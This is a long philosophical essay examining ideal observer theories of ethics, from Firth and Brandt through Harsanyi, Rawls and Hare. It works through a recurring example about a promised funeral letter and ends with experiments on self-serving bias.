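Firth considered adding love and compassion to the ideal observer's traits but decided against it. He didn't think adding them would be a logical mistake, but he doubted that a loving man is for that reason a better judge, "however superior as a person". He thought love helps a judge by making her find out more about people and care less about her own advantage, and the ideal observer is already knowledgeable and disinterested.

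A man who enjoys everyone's pain equally could meet all of Firth's requirements for an ideal observer except that of being otherwise normal. He could know every fact and picture it vividly, which would only increase his pleasure. He can describe what he enjoys without naming anyone, so he could be disinterested and dispassionate in Firth's sense, and he could enjoy the same act equally every time. To exclude him, Firth relies on the psychological claim that normal people who fully imagine someone's pain, with nothing to gain from it, will be against it. That seems true of most of us, but it isn't true by definition.

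Campbell prefers to exclude the sadist openly. His observer has an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures, for its own sake, and otherwise has as simple a mind as possible. Campbell notes that philosophers often credit Firth with a benevolent observer, although Firth had rejected one. Campbell also accepts that his change makes welfare the only thing with moral value in itself. Anyone who believes that a promise can bind us even when breaking it would harm nobody will say that Campbell decided whether only welfare matters when he chose the observer.

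### Two observers and a letter

Suppose Ruth's mother, shortly before she dies, makes Ruth promise to read a letter aloud at the funeral. Ruth opens it afterwards and finds two pages of contempt for her brother Daniel. Nobody else knows about the promise. Reading the letter would humiliate Daniel in front of everyone he grew up with, but burning it would break her promise to her mother.

Two ideal observers, Anna and Bruno, consider what Ruth should do. Both know what the letter contains, why the mother wrote it and how long Daniel would go on thinking about it. Both can imagine his face in the front pew and the mother's relief when Ruth gave her word. Neither favours Daniel for being Daniel, and each would react the same way tomorrow. But cruelty upsets Anna more than broken promises do, while Bruno is more upset by broken promises. Most readers probably know normal people of both kinds.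 So Anna disapproves of reading the letter, and Bruno disapproves of burning it.

On Firth's analysis, reading the letter is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. Bruno wouldn't, so "reading it is wrong" is false. "Burning it is wrong" is also false, because Anna wouldn't disapprove of burning it. If "permissible" just means "not wrong", Ruth may do either, even though each observer condemns one of the options. So if ideal observers disagree, Firth's theory remains absolutist, but neither Anna's verdict nor Bruno's is true, whereas under relativism both would be.

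The number of cases they would disagree about depends on how different they are. Let *c* be the seriousness of the cruelty and *p* the seriousness of the broken promise, on a scale that the two observers share. Suppose Anna counts cruelty double, so she disapproves of reading the letter when 2*c* > *p*. Bruno counts promises double, so he disapproves of reading it only when *c* > 2*p*. If the cruelty is more than twice as serious as the broken promise, both condemn reading the letter. If it is less than half as serious, both condemn burning it. They disagree only in between. Nobody can really measure cruelty and promises on one scale, but the example shows that observers can have lasting differences in temperament and still agree about a lot.

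Jaśtal gives three reasons why adding a seventh quality to Firth's observer, such as a fixed ratio between the two aversions, won't work in general. First, we have no complete theory of which traits affect moral reactions. Second, for many traits, such as appetite for risk, love of quiet or a tendency to depression, it is unclear that there is any proper amount to specify. Third, we would need grounds for calling one amount ideal and another disqualifying. He takes the fear of death and suffering as an example from the philosopher Włodzimierz Galewicz. An observer without this fear would hardly be human, but to specify how much he should have, someone has to decide how much suffering is worse than dying, which is a moral decision.

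### Brandt's evidence and Firth's answer

Brandt raised the disagreement problem in 1955, although he admired the theory. According to his list of its merits, which Kawall reproduces, the theory explains why people can agree about exactly what somebody did and still disagree about whether it was wrong. It also explains why we want advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, and why we drop our earlier opinions once we notice that they served our interests. It gives feelings a place in moral thinking while allowing that moral opinions can be mistaken.

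Brandt doubted, though, that Firth's six qualities determine how an observer would react. Psychology and ethnology seemed to him to show that people from different cultures may react differently to the same act even when they have the same information and no personal involvement. In a well-known case from his own fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, children played with captured birds so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a difference in belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one.

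Firth replied that no such study could settle the question. Nobody has shown that gaps in knowledge, personal interests and a failure to understand others can't fully explain the moral differences we find. For example, a Hopi father may believe that the bird is in pain without ever having pictured the pain vividly, and an anthropologist who asks him about his beliefs won't discover this. Firth also thought he didn't need to specify the observers' temperaments. On Jaśtal's account, he assumed that observers with the same knowledge, impartiality and power to imagine other people's feelings would also be alike in their remaining traits, including their fear of death.

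This is a fair defence against Brandt's evidence, but it also protects Firth's view from any other evidence, since nobody has met an omnipercipient person. Jaśtal concludes that neither philosopher can win the argument, because we cannot test how an ideal observer would react, and whatever we imagine one feeling is a projection of our own reactions.

I think Firth is in the weaker position, because Brandt has much less to prove. *Ideal Disagreement* (2010) compares two kinds of disagreement. If your thermometer reads 25 degrees and mine reads 20, I learn that one of them is probably faulty, but merely imagining that yours reads 25 teaches me nothing. Disagreement between ideal judges, by contrast, matters just as much if it is only possible. Bruno's reaction isn't evidence of a fault in Anna, since neither of them has one. It matters only whether a judge with all six qualities could react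 as Bruno does, not whether Bruno exists. So Brandt didn't really need the Hopi, because a single possible observer like Bruno is enough. Firth has to rule out every such observer, and even a survey in which every careful person sided with Anna wouldn't rule them out.

Brandt thought that in practice a person who uses Firth's analysis can only ask what he himself would feel if he were an ideal observer, and this brings back the word "I". In *Ethical Theory* (1959) he instead described the qualified attitude method for testing moral judgements. We ask whether we would keep the attitude behind a judgement if we were impartial, well informed and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and not exhausted, enraged or depressed. The attitude should also fit a consistent set of general principles.

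Suppose Ruth wants to read the letter aloud and applies this test. If she finds that she is still furious about the care bill, her attitude doesn't qualify. But she may calm down, think about Daniel's humiliation for a week, and still believe that she has to keep her promise. If her aunt has taken the same care and believes the opposite, the method doesn't settle their disagreement.

Before calling this relativism, Brandt would ask whether they are judging the same situation. Perhaps the aunt thinks that a promise doesn't bind when the person who asked for it concealed what it involved, and Ruth has never considered that the mother kept the envelope sealed, in which case they still have something to discuss. We should say that both judgements are equally justified only if Ruth and the aunt rely on the same features of the case, reach opposite conclusions and can find no mistake in each other's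 reasoning. Brandt was prepared to accept that result. Because he offered his method as a standard of correctness and not as the meaning of "wrong", occasional disagreements of this kind do less damage to his view than to Firth's analysis.

### Carson and Taliaferro on whether observers could differ

In *The Status of Morality* (1984), Thomas Carson allowed for disagreement among ideal observers. He argued that if they would all have the same attitudes on some moral issues but not on others, the theory supports a position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Where all observers agree, the answer holds for everyone. Where they don't, a relativist can say that a judgement is correct for a particular person if she would still make it as an ideal observer. If Ruth would be like Bruno as an ideal observer, and her aunt like Anna, then Ruth ought to keep the promise by her own standard,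 and her aunt isn't mistaken in disapproving.

Ben-Moshe cites Carson to support a similar division in Smith. Smith remarked that manners highly esteemed in Russia would seem barbaric at the French court, and that habits which could make a Polish nobleman seem stingy would count as extravagant in Amsterdam. Ben-Moshe thinks that each society may have its own impartial spectator for such matters. A universal spectator, who represents no particular society, then sets limits such as the prohibition of slavery and genocide.

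The intermediate position is attractive because it doesn't treat every moral question as doubtful on account of the hard ones. But it doesn't fully fit how people argue. When Ruth and her aunt argue about the letter, each thinks the other is wrong, not that she is reporting what is correct for herself. Firth wanted an absolutist analysis because people use moral words in this way. Jaśtal agrees that they do, but adds that this doesn't show the usage is justified. People may talk as if every moral question had one answer when some have two or none.

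Taliaferro replied to Carson in *Relativizing the Ideal Observer Theory* (1988), arguing that there is no reason to think ideal observers would disagree. The moral disagreements we have seen were always between people who lacked something an ideal observer would have. In his later encyclopedia entry, Taliaferro lists an "affective awareness" of everyone's point of view among the qualities that such theories often require. This means feeling how things are for the people involved, not just knowing it. A defender could use this requirement against the example of the letter. Perhaps we find Bruno believable only because we imagine him a little cold, and he might not still care more about the promise if he really felt Daniel's humiliation as Daniel would.

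This is a good reason to distrust our first impression of the case. But Anna also has to feel what the promise meant to a frightened woman in her last week. Even when both observers have felt everything there is to feel, they still have to weigh one thing against the other, and their shared feelings don't determine the weights. Two people who love both the sea and their city may know exactly what each place is like and still move to different places. Taliaferro is right that nobody has proved that ideal observers would disagree, but Firth's analysis requires them to agree, and nobody has proved that either.

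### Could one mind take in every life?

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a difficulty for a neighbouring theory, the "full-information" account, on which what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything about the lives open to her. To compare life as a nun with life as a nightclub singer, she has to know what each is like from the inside. She might live them one after the other, but a novice who remembers twenty years of nightclubs doesn't experience the convent as a girl of eighteen does. Sobel considers wiping her memory between lives and restoring it all at the end. But she would still have to compare the lives from some point of view, and whichever life's concerns she brings to the comparison, the other life will seem empty. Rosati argues that a person's character affects how information strikes her, so there may be no single point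 of view from which she could appreciate all her possible lives.

Firth's observer has the same problem with many people at once. If Ruth's mother is awake at three in the morning after a fall, the worst part of her night is not knowing whether anyone will come. The observer knows that Ruth will arrive at twenty past three, so he can't share that uncertainty. Brandt had argued much the same against Firth. A being who knows everything can never feel surprise, disappointment or anxiety, and it is doubtful that someone who lacks so much of our emotional life would react as a normal human being. Jaśtal adds that if the observer identifies equally with everyone in a quarrel, he feels Ruth's resentment and Daniel's with the same force, and may have no steady reaction of his own left.

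A defender can answer part of this. We can imagine not knowing something we know, as people do when they reread a novel and still dread what is about to happen to the heroine. The observer also only has to react to what other people do to the mother, not lead her life. But the dread is weaker on rereading, and Firth asked for perfect vividness.

If a perfectly omnipercipient mind is impossible, there can be no ideal observers, which seriously damages Firth's analysis. The statement that any ideal observer would disapprove of an act would then be only vacuously true, like the statement that every round square is red. On the standard logic of such statements, it would be true of every act, including kind ones. A defender could replace the perfect observer with a series of better and better judges. An act would be wrong if, from some point on, the judges kept disapproving of it however much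 more they learned and imagined. This version doesn't require any single mind to take in everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the judges' reactions will ever settle, or that Anna's would settle where Bruno's do.

### Could we know what such a being would feel?

An ideal observer would know what effects a white lie told today will have in two hundred years. If his reaction depends on those effects, we can hardly predict it. Sayre-McCord presents this as a consideration behind Hume's theory, and adds that even honest people would estimate such effects differently and so would have no common standard for coordinating what they do.

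Kawall also distinguishes facts that it would be bizarre to care about from facts that are merely hidden. We can't rule out that the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but nobody has given a reason to believe it, and the best people we know of show no sign of thinking that way. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. There is no evidence that she considered the motion of distant comets before doing so. He suggests that if we study such people, ask them for advice and imitate them, we can expect our reactions to move closer to those of a virtuous observer.

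Hidden facts are more troublesome. A brilliant liar can hide his motives from everyone, including people who try to imitate the observer, and nobody can foresee some consequences. Kawall answers that in such cases we don't know what is right, and that every serious moral theory has to allow for this. Utilitarians can't foresee all the consequences either, and Kantians can't always tell which maxims could serve as universal laws. Kawall thinks Hume's general point of view is no easier to reach, since it requires knowing people's real motives and deciding who belongs to the "narrow circle" around them. Two people who disagree will each believe they have reached it.

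He also separates what is right from what a person is justified in doing given the information she has. A madman who tries to poison a village by putting fluoride in its water, but happens to add just enough to strengthen everyone's teeth, has done the right thing but deserves no praise. Someone who takes every reasonable care may still do the wrong thing without being at fault, so nobody is to blame for failing to guess what an all-knowing being would feel.

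I find this convincing for everyday cases, but the appeal to exemplary people has two limits. First, it works best for an observer who has the virtues. Kawall proposes such an observer, on condition that somebody can say independently what the virtues are. Firth's observer has no compassion by definition, so Day's compassion is a guide to his reactions only if Firth was right that knowledge and disinterestedness produce the same reactions. Second, exemplary people disagree too. Day remained a pacifist throughout the Second World War, while the German pastor Dietrich Bonhoeffer, whom many admire just as much, joined the conspiracy against Hitler. Someone who wants to know whether an ideal observer would approve of killing a tyrant can find an exemplary person on either side, and she won't learn which to follow by finding out more about either of them.

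### Approval and rightness

Ruth's aunt might say that an ideal observer would disapprove of reading the letter because reading it is wrong. Firth reverses this explanation, since on his theory the wrongness consists in the observer's disapproval. Plato's Socrates asked Euthyphro a question of the same form, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it.

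The objection is usually a dilemma. If the observer has reasons for disapproving, such as Daniel's humiliation, those reasons seem to make the act wrong by themselves, and the observer is unnecessary. If he has no reasons, his disapproval is arbitrary and we can ignore it.

Firth can answer the dilemma as it stands by accepting that the observer has reasons. The observer disapproves because of the humiliation, which is a non-moral fact, and not because he notices that the act is already wrong. His disapproval then explains why humiliating people counts as wrong. Jokes may work in a similar way. People laugh at a joke because of its timing and its last line, yet it's plausible that nothing would be funny if nobody were disposed to laugh. Their laughter explains why that sort of timing counts as funny.

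David Enoch has raised a harder question, most recently against Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Philosophers who think our responses make things right or wrong usually privilege some responses over others, and Enoch asks what entitles them to do so. A realist can easily answer that informed and unbiased judges are better at detecting what is right or wrong, just as a thermometer is more accurate out of direct sunlight. But if the judge's reactions make things right or wrong, why should an informed judge's reactions count for more than an ignorant one's?

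Firth's best answer is that he took the observer's qualities from ordinary practice. We already withdraw a moral opinion when we learn that we had our facts wrong or had something to gain, and Firth extends that practice to an ideal. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* supports him with the example of a woman who condemns an act while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew more and felt what the people involved feel. Her position is very odd, because she seems to admit that her judgement is mistaken and yet keeps it. Moral judgement therefore seems to aim at the observer's point of view. But her position would be just as odd if the observer were only very good at detecting wrongness, so the argument doesn't settle whether he detects it or creates it.

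Some philosophers identify the observer with God, and critics object that it makes sense to say that even God might approve of something wrong. Taliaferro reports that defenders reply that it also seems to make sense to imagine water without H2O, although water is H2O and neither could exist without the other. The comparison shows that we can't refute the theory just by describing a mistaken observer. But the comparison isn't evidence for the theory, because chemists discovered what water is made of, and nobody has made a comparable discovery about wrongness.

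The letter is a problem for both sides. Someone who believes that the observer's reaction makes an act wrong has to say whether the act is wrong when Anna and Bruno react differently. A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, but both know every non-moral fact, neither has a favourite, and each has felt what Daniel and his mother felt. The realist then has to explain what the mistaken observer lacks, and it can't be any of the six qualities on Firth's list.

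## From impartial judging to rules for weighing people's interests

Anna and Bruno disagreed about the letter because neither could measure cruelty against a broken promise. But impartial judges can disagree even when they know exactly how much each person would gain or lose.

### Two policies for ten people

Suppose a council has to choose between two policies that affect ten people, and it has a single scale for how well each person's life goes. Under policy A, nine people are at 100 and one is at 10. Under policy B, all ten are at 80. The judge has no stake in the choice, knows all these figures, and can vividly imagine each person's life.

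If she goes by the average, she chooses A, because its average is 91 and B's is 80. If she looks only at the worst-off person, she chooses B, where that person has 80 instead of 10. She could also use the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten numbers multiplied together, which one very low number pulls down sharply. It is 80 for B and about 79.4 for A, so she chooses B. If the tenth person had 11 under A instead of 10, A would have the higher geometric mean. A would have the higher average even if the tenth person had nothing, but it would have the higher minimum only if the tenth person had more than 80.

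Under all three rules, it doesn't matter who is who. If Ruth is the tenth person and trades places with one of the nine, none of the figures changes, so a judge who follows any of these rules passes the swap test. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the requirement as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle stops the judge from counting the mayor's cousin twice, but it still allows her to look only at the best-off person and choose A because 100 is more than 80, or even to prefer whichever policy has the lowest total.

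A judge can also be impartial without adding up people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case, discussed by the philosopher John Taurek, in which a lifeguard can save either one drowning person or five others. Most people think she should save the five. Taurek objected that this would leave the one with no chance, and thought she would show everyone equal respect by tossing a coin, which gives each of the six a 50 per cent chance. Neither saving the five nor tossing a coin would show favouritism.

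### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

Sidgwick thought that impartiality led to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total happiness. He found it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe, and evident that a rational being has to aim at good generally, not just part of it. Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but doubts the second. He argues that each of us also has our own life to live, which may give us reasons that do not hold from the point of view of the universe, apart from what we owe to family and friends.

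A judge who accepts both claims still has to know what "no more important" means. If it means that a gain of a given size counts equally whoever receives it, and however well off they already are, she has to add up gains and losses, and she will choose A. If it means only that nobody's good counts for more because of who they are, a judge who protects the worst-off person can accept it too. Sidgwick evidently had the stronger meaning in mind. He would use equality only to break ties between arrangements with the same total, as Rawls notes in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). He also seems to have thought that the good of many people is made up of individual goods much as one person's good is made up of good moments.

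Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that people's welfare should be added together. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi tried to justify this assumption.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi asked what a judge would choose if she had an equal chance of being each of the people concerned. This turns a question about ten people into a question about one person's gamble, and economists already had a theory of how a rational person gambles. Another economist, William Vickrey, had suggested something similar in 1945.

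The theory assigns numbers, called utilities, to outcomes. Suppose Ruth would most like to spend next week at the seaside and least like to spend it in hospital. We give the seaside a utility of 1 and the hospital 0. If she is indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the seaside and a 30 per cent chance of the hospital, staying at home has a utility of 0.7. If her preferences meet a few consistency conditions, we can find the value to her of any gamble, called its expected utility, by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

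Harsanyi's observer considers a policy that affects *n* people as if she had a probability of 1/*n* of turning out to be each of them. When she imagines being Daniel, she takes over his tastes along with his salary, so she ranks prospects for Daniel exactly as he ranks them himself. If *u*₁ is the utility of the first person's life, *u*₂ that of the second, and so on, the expected utility of the policy is

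*W* = (1/*n*) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ).

This is the average, and she prefers the policy with the higher *W*. If the figures for the ten people are utilities, moving from B to A gives her a 90 per cent chance of gaining 20 (an expected gain of 18) and a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 (an expected loss of 7), so A is better by 11. As long as the number of people is fixed, the average and the total always rank policies in the same order.

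### What the argument assumes

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds that Harsanyi needed three assumptions besides expected utility theory.

Harsanyi's observer must give herself an equal chance of being each person. He reasoned that an impartial judge chooses as if she did not know her own position, and that not knowing it means having an equal chance of being in every position. Mongin thinks neither step follows, and finds the step from ignorance to equal chances especially weak. Someone who knows nothing about a coin, for example, has no particular reason to believe it is fair.

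Harsanyi's observer must also adopt each person's tastes. Vickrey's observer does not know what income she will have but keeps her own preferences. Mongin objects that this is not impartial enough for a moral judgement, because she should give her own preferences no more weight than anyone else's. Smith's opening pages left it unclear whether we should imagine another person's situation with our own likes and dislikes or with theirs. Harsanyi chose the other person's in a 1955 footnote.

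Finally, all observers must agree on how to compare one person's life with another's, which is the most demanding of the three assumptions. Ruth's utilities run from 0 to 1, and so do Daniel's, but her 0 may be much worse than his. Suppose the siblings are choosing between two ways to split the cost of their mother's care. If Ruth pays 450 euros and Daniel 1,350, the utility is 0.8 for Ruth and 0.3 for Daniel. If they pay 900 each, it is 0.5 for Ruth and 0.7 for Daniel. Bruno thinks the distance from worst to best is the same for both siblings, so he gets averages of 0.55 and 0.6 and prefers 900 each. Anna thinks the distance is twice as great for Ruth, so she doubles Ruth's figures, gets 0.95 and 0.85, and prefers the unequal split. They disagree even though they accept the same facts, respect the siblings' own preferences and use the same formula.

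Mongin concludes that Harsanyi's argument cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality. Unless we assume that observers compare lives in the same way, each observer may have her own utilitarian formula.

Economists can remove the disagreement by stipulating a common scale. Under the rule that Karni and Weymark call relative utilitarianism, each person's worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1 before the scores are added up. If A and B are the only options, each of the nine has 1 under A and 0 under B, and the tenth person has the reverse. The rule is impartial, but with only two options it amounts to a vote, so A wins by nine to one and would win by the same margin even if the nine gained only a single point each.

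### Diamond and the coin toss

Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients who need it equally. Each would have a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the doctors give it to the first patient, Harsanyi's observer has an even chance of being either patient, so her expected utility is one half. It is still one half if they toss a coin, so she has no reason to prefer the coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

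This is an objection to expected utility theory as a guide to moral judgement. According to that theory, an observer who thinks it equally good for either patient to have the kidney must think a lottery between these two outcomes is just as good. Diamond thought fairness could make the lottery better than either outcome.

Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make anything fairer. Even if they do, he added, birth was already a lottery that gave everyone an equal chance of being either patient. That is a poor answer to the patient who doesn't get the kidney, because nobody ever held such a lottery. He had no chance of getting the kidney, and learning that he might have been somebody else doesn't change that.

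*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010) instead separates the observer's imaginary chance of being each person from the risks that people really face. Its observer can work out each patient's expected utility, transform it, for example by taking the square root, and then average the results. Giving the kidney to one patient outright scores 0.5, the average of √1 and √0. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores √0.5, or about 0.71. This observer is as impartial as Harsanyi's, but she prefers the coin toss.

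### What the utilities measure

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. Utilities come from people's preferences between gambles, and Harsanyi did not show that they measure how well people's lives go. Suppose Ruth would rather keep a moderately good life than accept an even chance of doubling her well-being or losing it all. Then her utility rises more slowly than her well-being, so adding up utilities is not the same as adding up well-being.

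Suppose the figures of 100, 80 and 10 in the ten-person example measure well-being, and that utility is the square root of well-being. The average utility is then about 9.32 for A and 8.94 for B. A is still better, but only as good as giving everyone about 87. If utility is the logarithm of well-being, the observer is more cautious. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, so she ranks the policies by the geometric mean of well-being and narrowly chooses B. The more cautious she is, the closer she comes to considering only the worst-off person. Harsanyi's formula therefore fits several views about inequality, including prioritarianism, on which a gain matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off.

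Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but think Harsanyi still established an important connection. In his framework, the right attitude to risk in one person's life determines the right attitude to inequality between people. To reach utilitarianism, he would have to show that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. The philosopher John Broome points out that this seems implausible at first, because playing double or nothing with one's well-being on a fair coin toss would then be just as good for anyone as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk answer that, if everyone must have the same attitude to risk, neutrality seems to have a special claim because it is symmetrical, but symmetry is a weak reason to accept such a gamble with a whole life.

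A more promising reply is that well-being may have no natural units. If someone says that one box is twice the size of another, she may mean twice the height or twice the volume, and we have to decide which. Broome suggests using gambles to set the units of well-being, so that utility measures well-being by definition. Averaging utility then ranks policies by well-being per person, as utilitarians want. But an opponent of A can accept the definition and still disagree with utilitarians about the figures rather than the formula, by holding that the fall from 80 to 10 is far worse than a loss of 70 on the old scale.

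### Rawls's veil of ignorance

Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they will be, but he thought they would reject the average. Behind his veil of ignorance, they know the general facts of psychology and economics but not their own abilities, social position, what they want from life or what their own society is like. The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) explains the purpose with the example of taxes for welfare. A man who knows he is rich may find it in his interest to call such taxes unjust, and a man who knows he is poor may find the opposite, so Rawls takes this knowledge away from both.

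The people behind the veil choose principles for the main institutions of their society. Rawls argues that they would first guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, and would not trade these for wealth. They would then allow inequalities of income and authority only if these benefit the least advantaged people and if the better positions are open to everyone. Rawls compares their choice to following the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone would design a society in a similar way if an enemy were going to assign him his place in it.

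Rawls admits that maximin is usually a bad rule. It requires us to stay at home if there is any chance of being run over on the way to work. He defends it only where we have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum we can secure, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He thinks all three conditions hold behind the veil, where people know too little to assign probabilities and the pursuit of utility might permit slavery. Someone who refused to estimate probabilities could not calculate that A is worth 91, and would know only that she might have to live at 10.

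Refusing all probabilities is the weakest part of this case. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Rawls's grounds for it spurious and find Harsanyi's reply to him persuasive. Rawls himself discusses a troublesome series of choices between an option that yields either nothing or *n* and one that yields either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is a million, maximin requires turning down a possible million for a guaranteed millionth, and Rawls agrees that for a large enough *n* this is irrational. He answers that such choices would not arise in a society with equal liberties and open careers. That may be true, but his principle then depends on favourable facts, and he criticises utilitarians for leaving so much to the facts.

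The danger of an intolerable outcome is a better argument, and it also applies to people who use probabilities. If a life at 10 is a life of slavery, a one-in-ten chance of it may well be too high. Rawls concedes that if people were cautious enough, maximising average utility would in practice come close to his principle. Experimenters can measure how cautious people are behind a makeshift veil, but not how cautious they should be.

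Rawls thinks the victims of such a gamble need a better objection than that nobody actually took it. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have agreed to maximise the average even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. The slaves might answer that he never ran that risk. But the agreement in Rawls's own theory is imaginary too, so Rawls thinks the slaves have to show that people behind the veil would have rejected the slaveholder's principle.

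### Does the spectator merge separate people?

Rawls has another objection to utilitarianism, which does not involve gambling. He describes an impartial, sympathetic spectator who imagines being each person in turn, feels their pleasures and pains as if they were his own, and approves of an arrangement according to the balance. He then chooses for a whole society as a shopper decides what to spend on food and what on clothes. This is reasonable for a shopper, who enjoys whatever she buys. But by treating everyone's desires as parts of one system, Rawls argues, the spectator merges many people into one, and utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". (His target is closer to Hume's spectator than to Smith's, who would not let a poor man steal from a rich one merely because the total would rise.)

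If policy A described ten days in one woman's life, she could put up with the bad day for the sake of the nine good ones. The tenth person can't do this, because he has only the bad one.

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why that should matter. If it is rational for me to put up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid a toothache, why is it not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when nothing else will spare Robinson a toothache as bad as mine? The obvious answer is that I benefit from my pain, while Jones gets nothing from his.

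But under B, each of the nine has 20 less than under A, and nobody compensates him either. Since each policy leaves somebody worse off than under the other, without compensation, the lack of compensation cannot by itself show that A is wrong. Rawls also assumes that the parties start from an equal division and that those who would gain least from an inequality have a kind of veto over it. If everyone starts at 80, the tenth person can veto the move to A. Starting from equality may well be right, but Rawls needs a reason for it beyond the impartiality he shares with Harsanyi.

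Harsanyi's second argument for adding involves no spectator, so nobody has to imagine living everyone's life. Suppose that each person's evaluation of prospects satisfies expected utility theory, and so does the moral evaluation. Suppose too that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good morally, and that if it is also better for somebody, it is morally better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that we can then represent the moral ranking as a weighted sum of individual utilities. They also regard the argument as individualistic, because it leaves no room for the interests of a state over and above those of its members.

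This answers the charge that utilitarians have to invent one giant person, but not the more worrying part of Rawls's objection, that many small gains can still outweigh one person's ruin. If utilities are simply added, one person's loss of 70 points is justified when 71 others gain one point each.

Rawls proposes a test, taken from Nagel, that avoids both gambling and merging. Suppose you are about to split into all the members of a society. Each will have a separate life and memories, and you care about each of them as you now care about yourself. You will certainly be the tenth person, and the other nine won't feel his misery or lighten it with their success. Rawls admits that it isn't obvious what you would choose, but he finds his own principles more plausible here than seeking the greatest total. People who are sure about A or B when they treat the choice as a gamble may be less sure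 when they consider it this way.

### Hare's archangel and two levels of thinking

Unlike Rawls, Hare thought we could weigh different people's desires as if they belonged to one person. He held that if I fully imagine being in your position, with your preferences, I acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in that position. I can then weigh that preference against my others. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he gives the example of a man who wants to move a bicycle so that he can park his car. The bicycle's owner would rather he left it alone, but the driver's wish is stronger, so he ought to move it. Hare's archangel can reason like this about any number of people, without missing a fact or favouring himself.

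Hare claimed to derive this from the logic of moral words. Anyone who makes a moral judgement must accept it for every similar case, including those in which he is the person affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most moral philosophers doubt that such a formal requirement can support such a demanding conclusion. A follower of Rawls can also meet the requirement by applying Rawls's principles to every similar case, whichever position he would occupy in it.

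Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles that we have learned and care about, such as keeping promises and not lying. At the critical level, we consider everyone's preferences and choose whatever satisfies them best overall. Hare's archangel needs only critical thinking. Human beings are short of time and information and easily persuade themselves that their own case is special, so Hare thought they should mostly keep to the intuitive level. They need critical thinking to decide which principles to teach and what to do when two of them conflict.

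This gave Hare an answer to examples like the slaveholder's. Critics of utilitarianism describe a society in which slavery produces the most satisfaction, and readers are appalled. Hare replied that slavery does not have this effect in the real world, and that people with a deep aversion to it act better than people who stop to calculate. He argued that they will feel the same aversion to an imaginary case, so their reaction is no evidence that utilitarianism is false. Rawls had already described utilitarians as treating our convictions about justice as "a socially useful illusion". He thought people should write equal liberty into their first principles to assure one another that they would not want to give it up even if the calculations came out against it.

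Hare's principles, like Smith's general rules, protect people from their own judgement when it is least reliable. Smith thought that such rules grow out of our reactions to particular acts, whereas Hare wanted to choose them by their results. But people can't easily tell when to stop following a principle and start calculating. Daniel may be convinced that his case calls for critical thinking, especially when half of a bill is at stake.

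If the ten people's preferences are as strong as the figures suggest, an archangel would choose policy A, but a human council should not necessarily do the same. Its members may regularly overestimate what the majority will gain and overlook how much one person will lose. Hare could then advise them to follow a principle of never leaving anybody far behind the rest, and they would choose B for utilitarian reasons.

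## What having a personal stake does to moral judgement

Daniel saves 450 euros a month if he and Ruth pay 900 each and ignore the hours she works for their mother. That could affect his judgement in several ways. He may attend selectively to the evidence, remembering every flight home he has paid for and forgetting how often Ruth drove to the hospital. He may choose a rule that favours him, such as "equal shares in cash". Or he may know that Ruth has the better case but prefer to keep the money.

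If Daniel just prefers the money, his offer is unfair but his judgement is fine. Croson and Konow (2009), in *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, use the term "self-serving bias" only for people who come to believe that what benefits them is fair, not for people who knowingly act unfairly. It is hard for an observer to tell which is true of Daniel, because he offers 900 euros either way. New facts might change his mind if he has fooled himself, but they won't help if he knew all along that the offer was unfair.

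In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis tested whether students' views of fair pay depended on which worker they imagined being. The students imagined that they and another person had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker received $25. When the other person had worked ten hours, the students thought on average that $30.29 was fair pay for that person. When the students had worked the ten hours themselves, the average rose to $35.24. Equal pay for the job would have given the ten-hour worker $25, and equal pay per hour about $35.71. Both rules are easy to defend, but more students preferred the hourly rule when they had worked longer themselves.

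### Reading a case from one side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments on how a personal stake affects the way people read evidence. The best known used a real lawsuit from Texas, in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. Before negotiating, each wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed how much the real judge had awarded.

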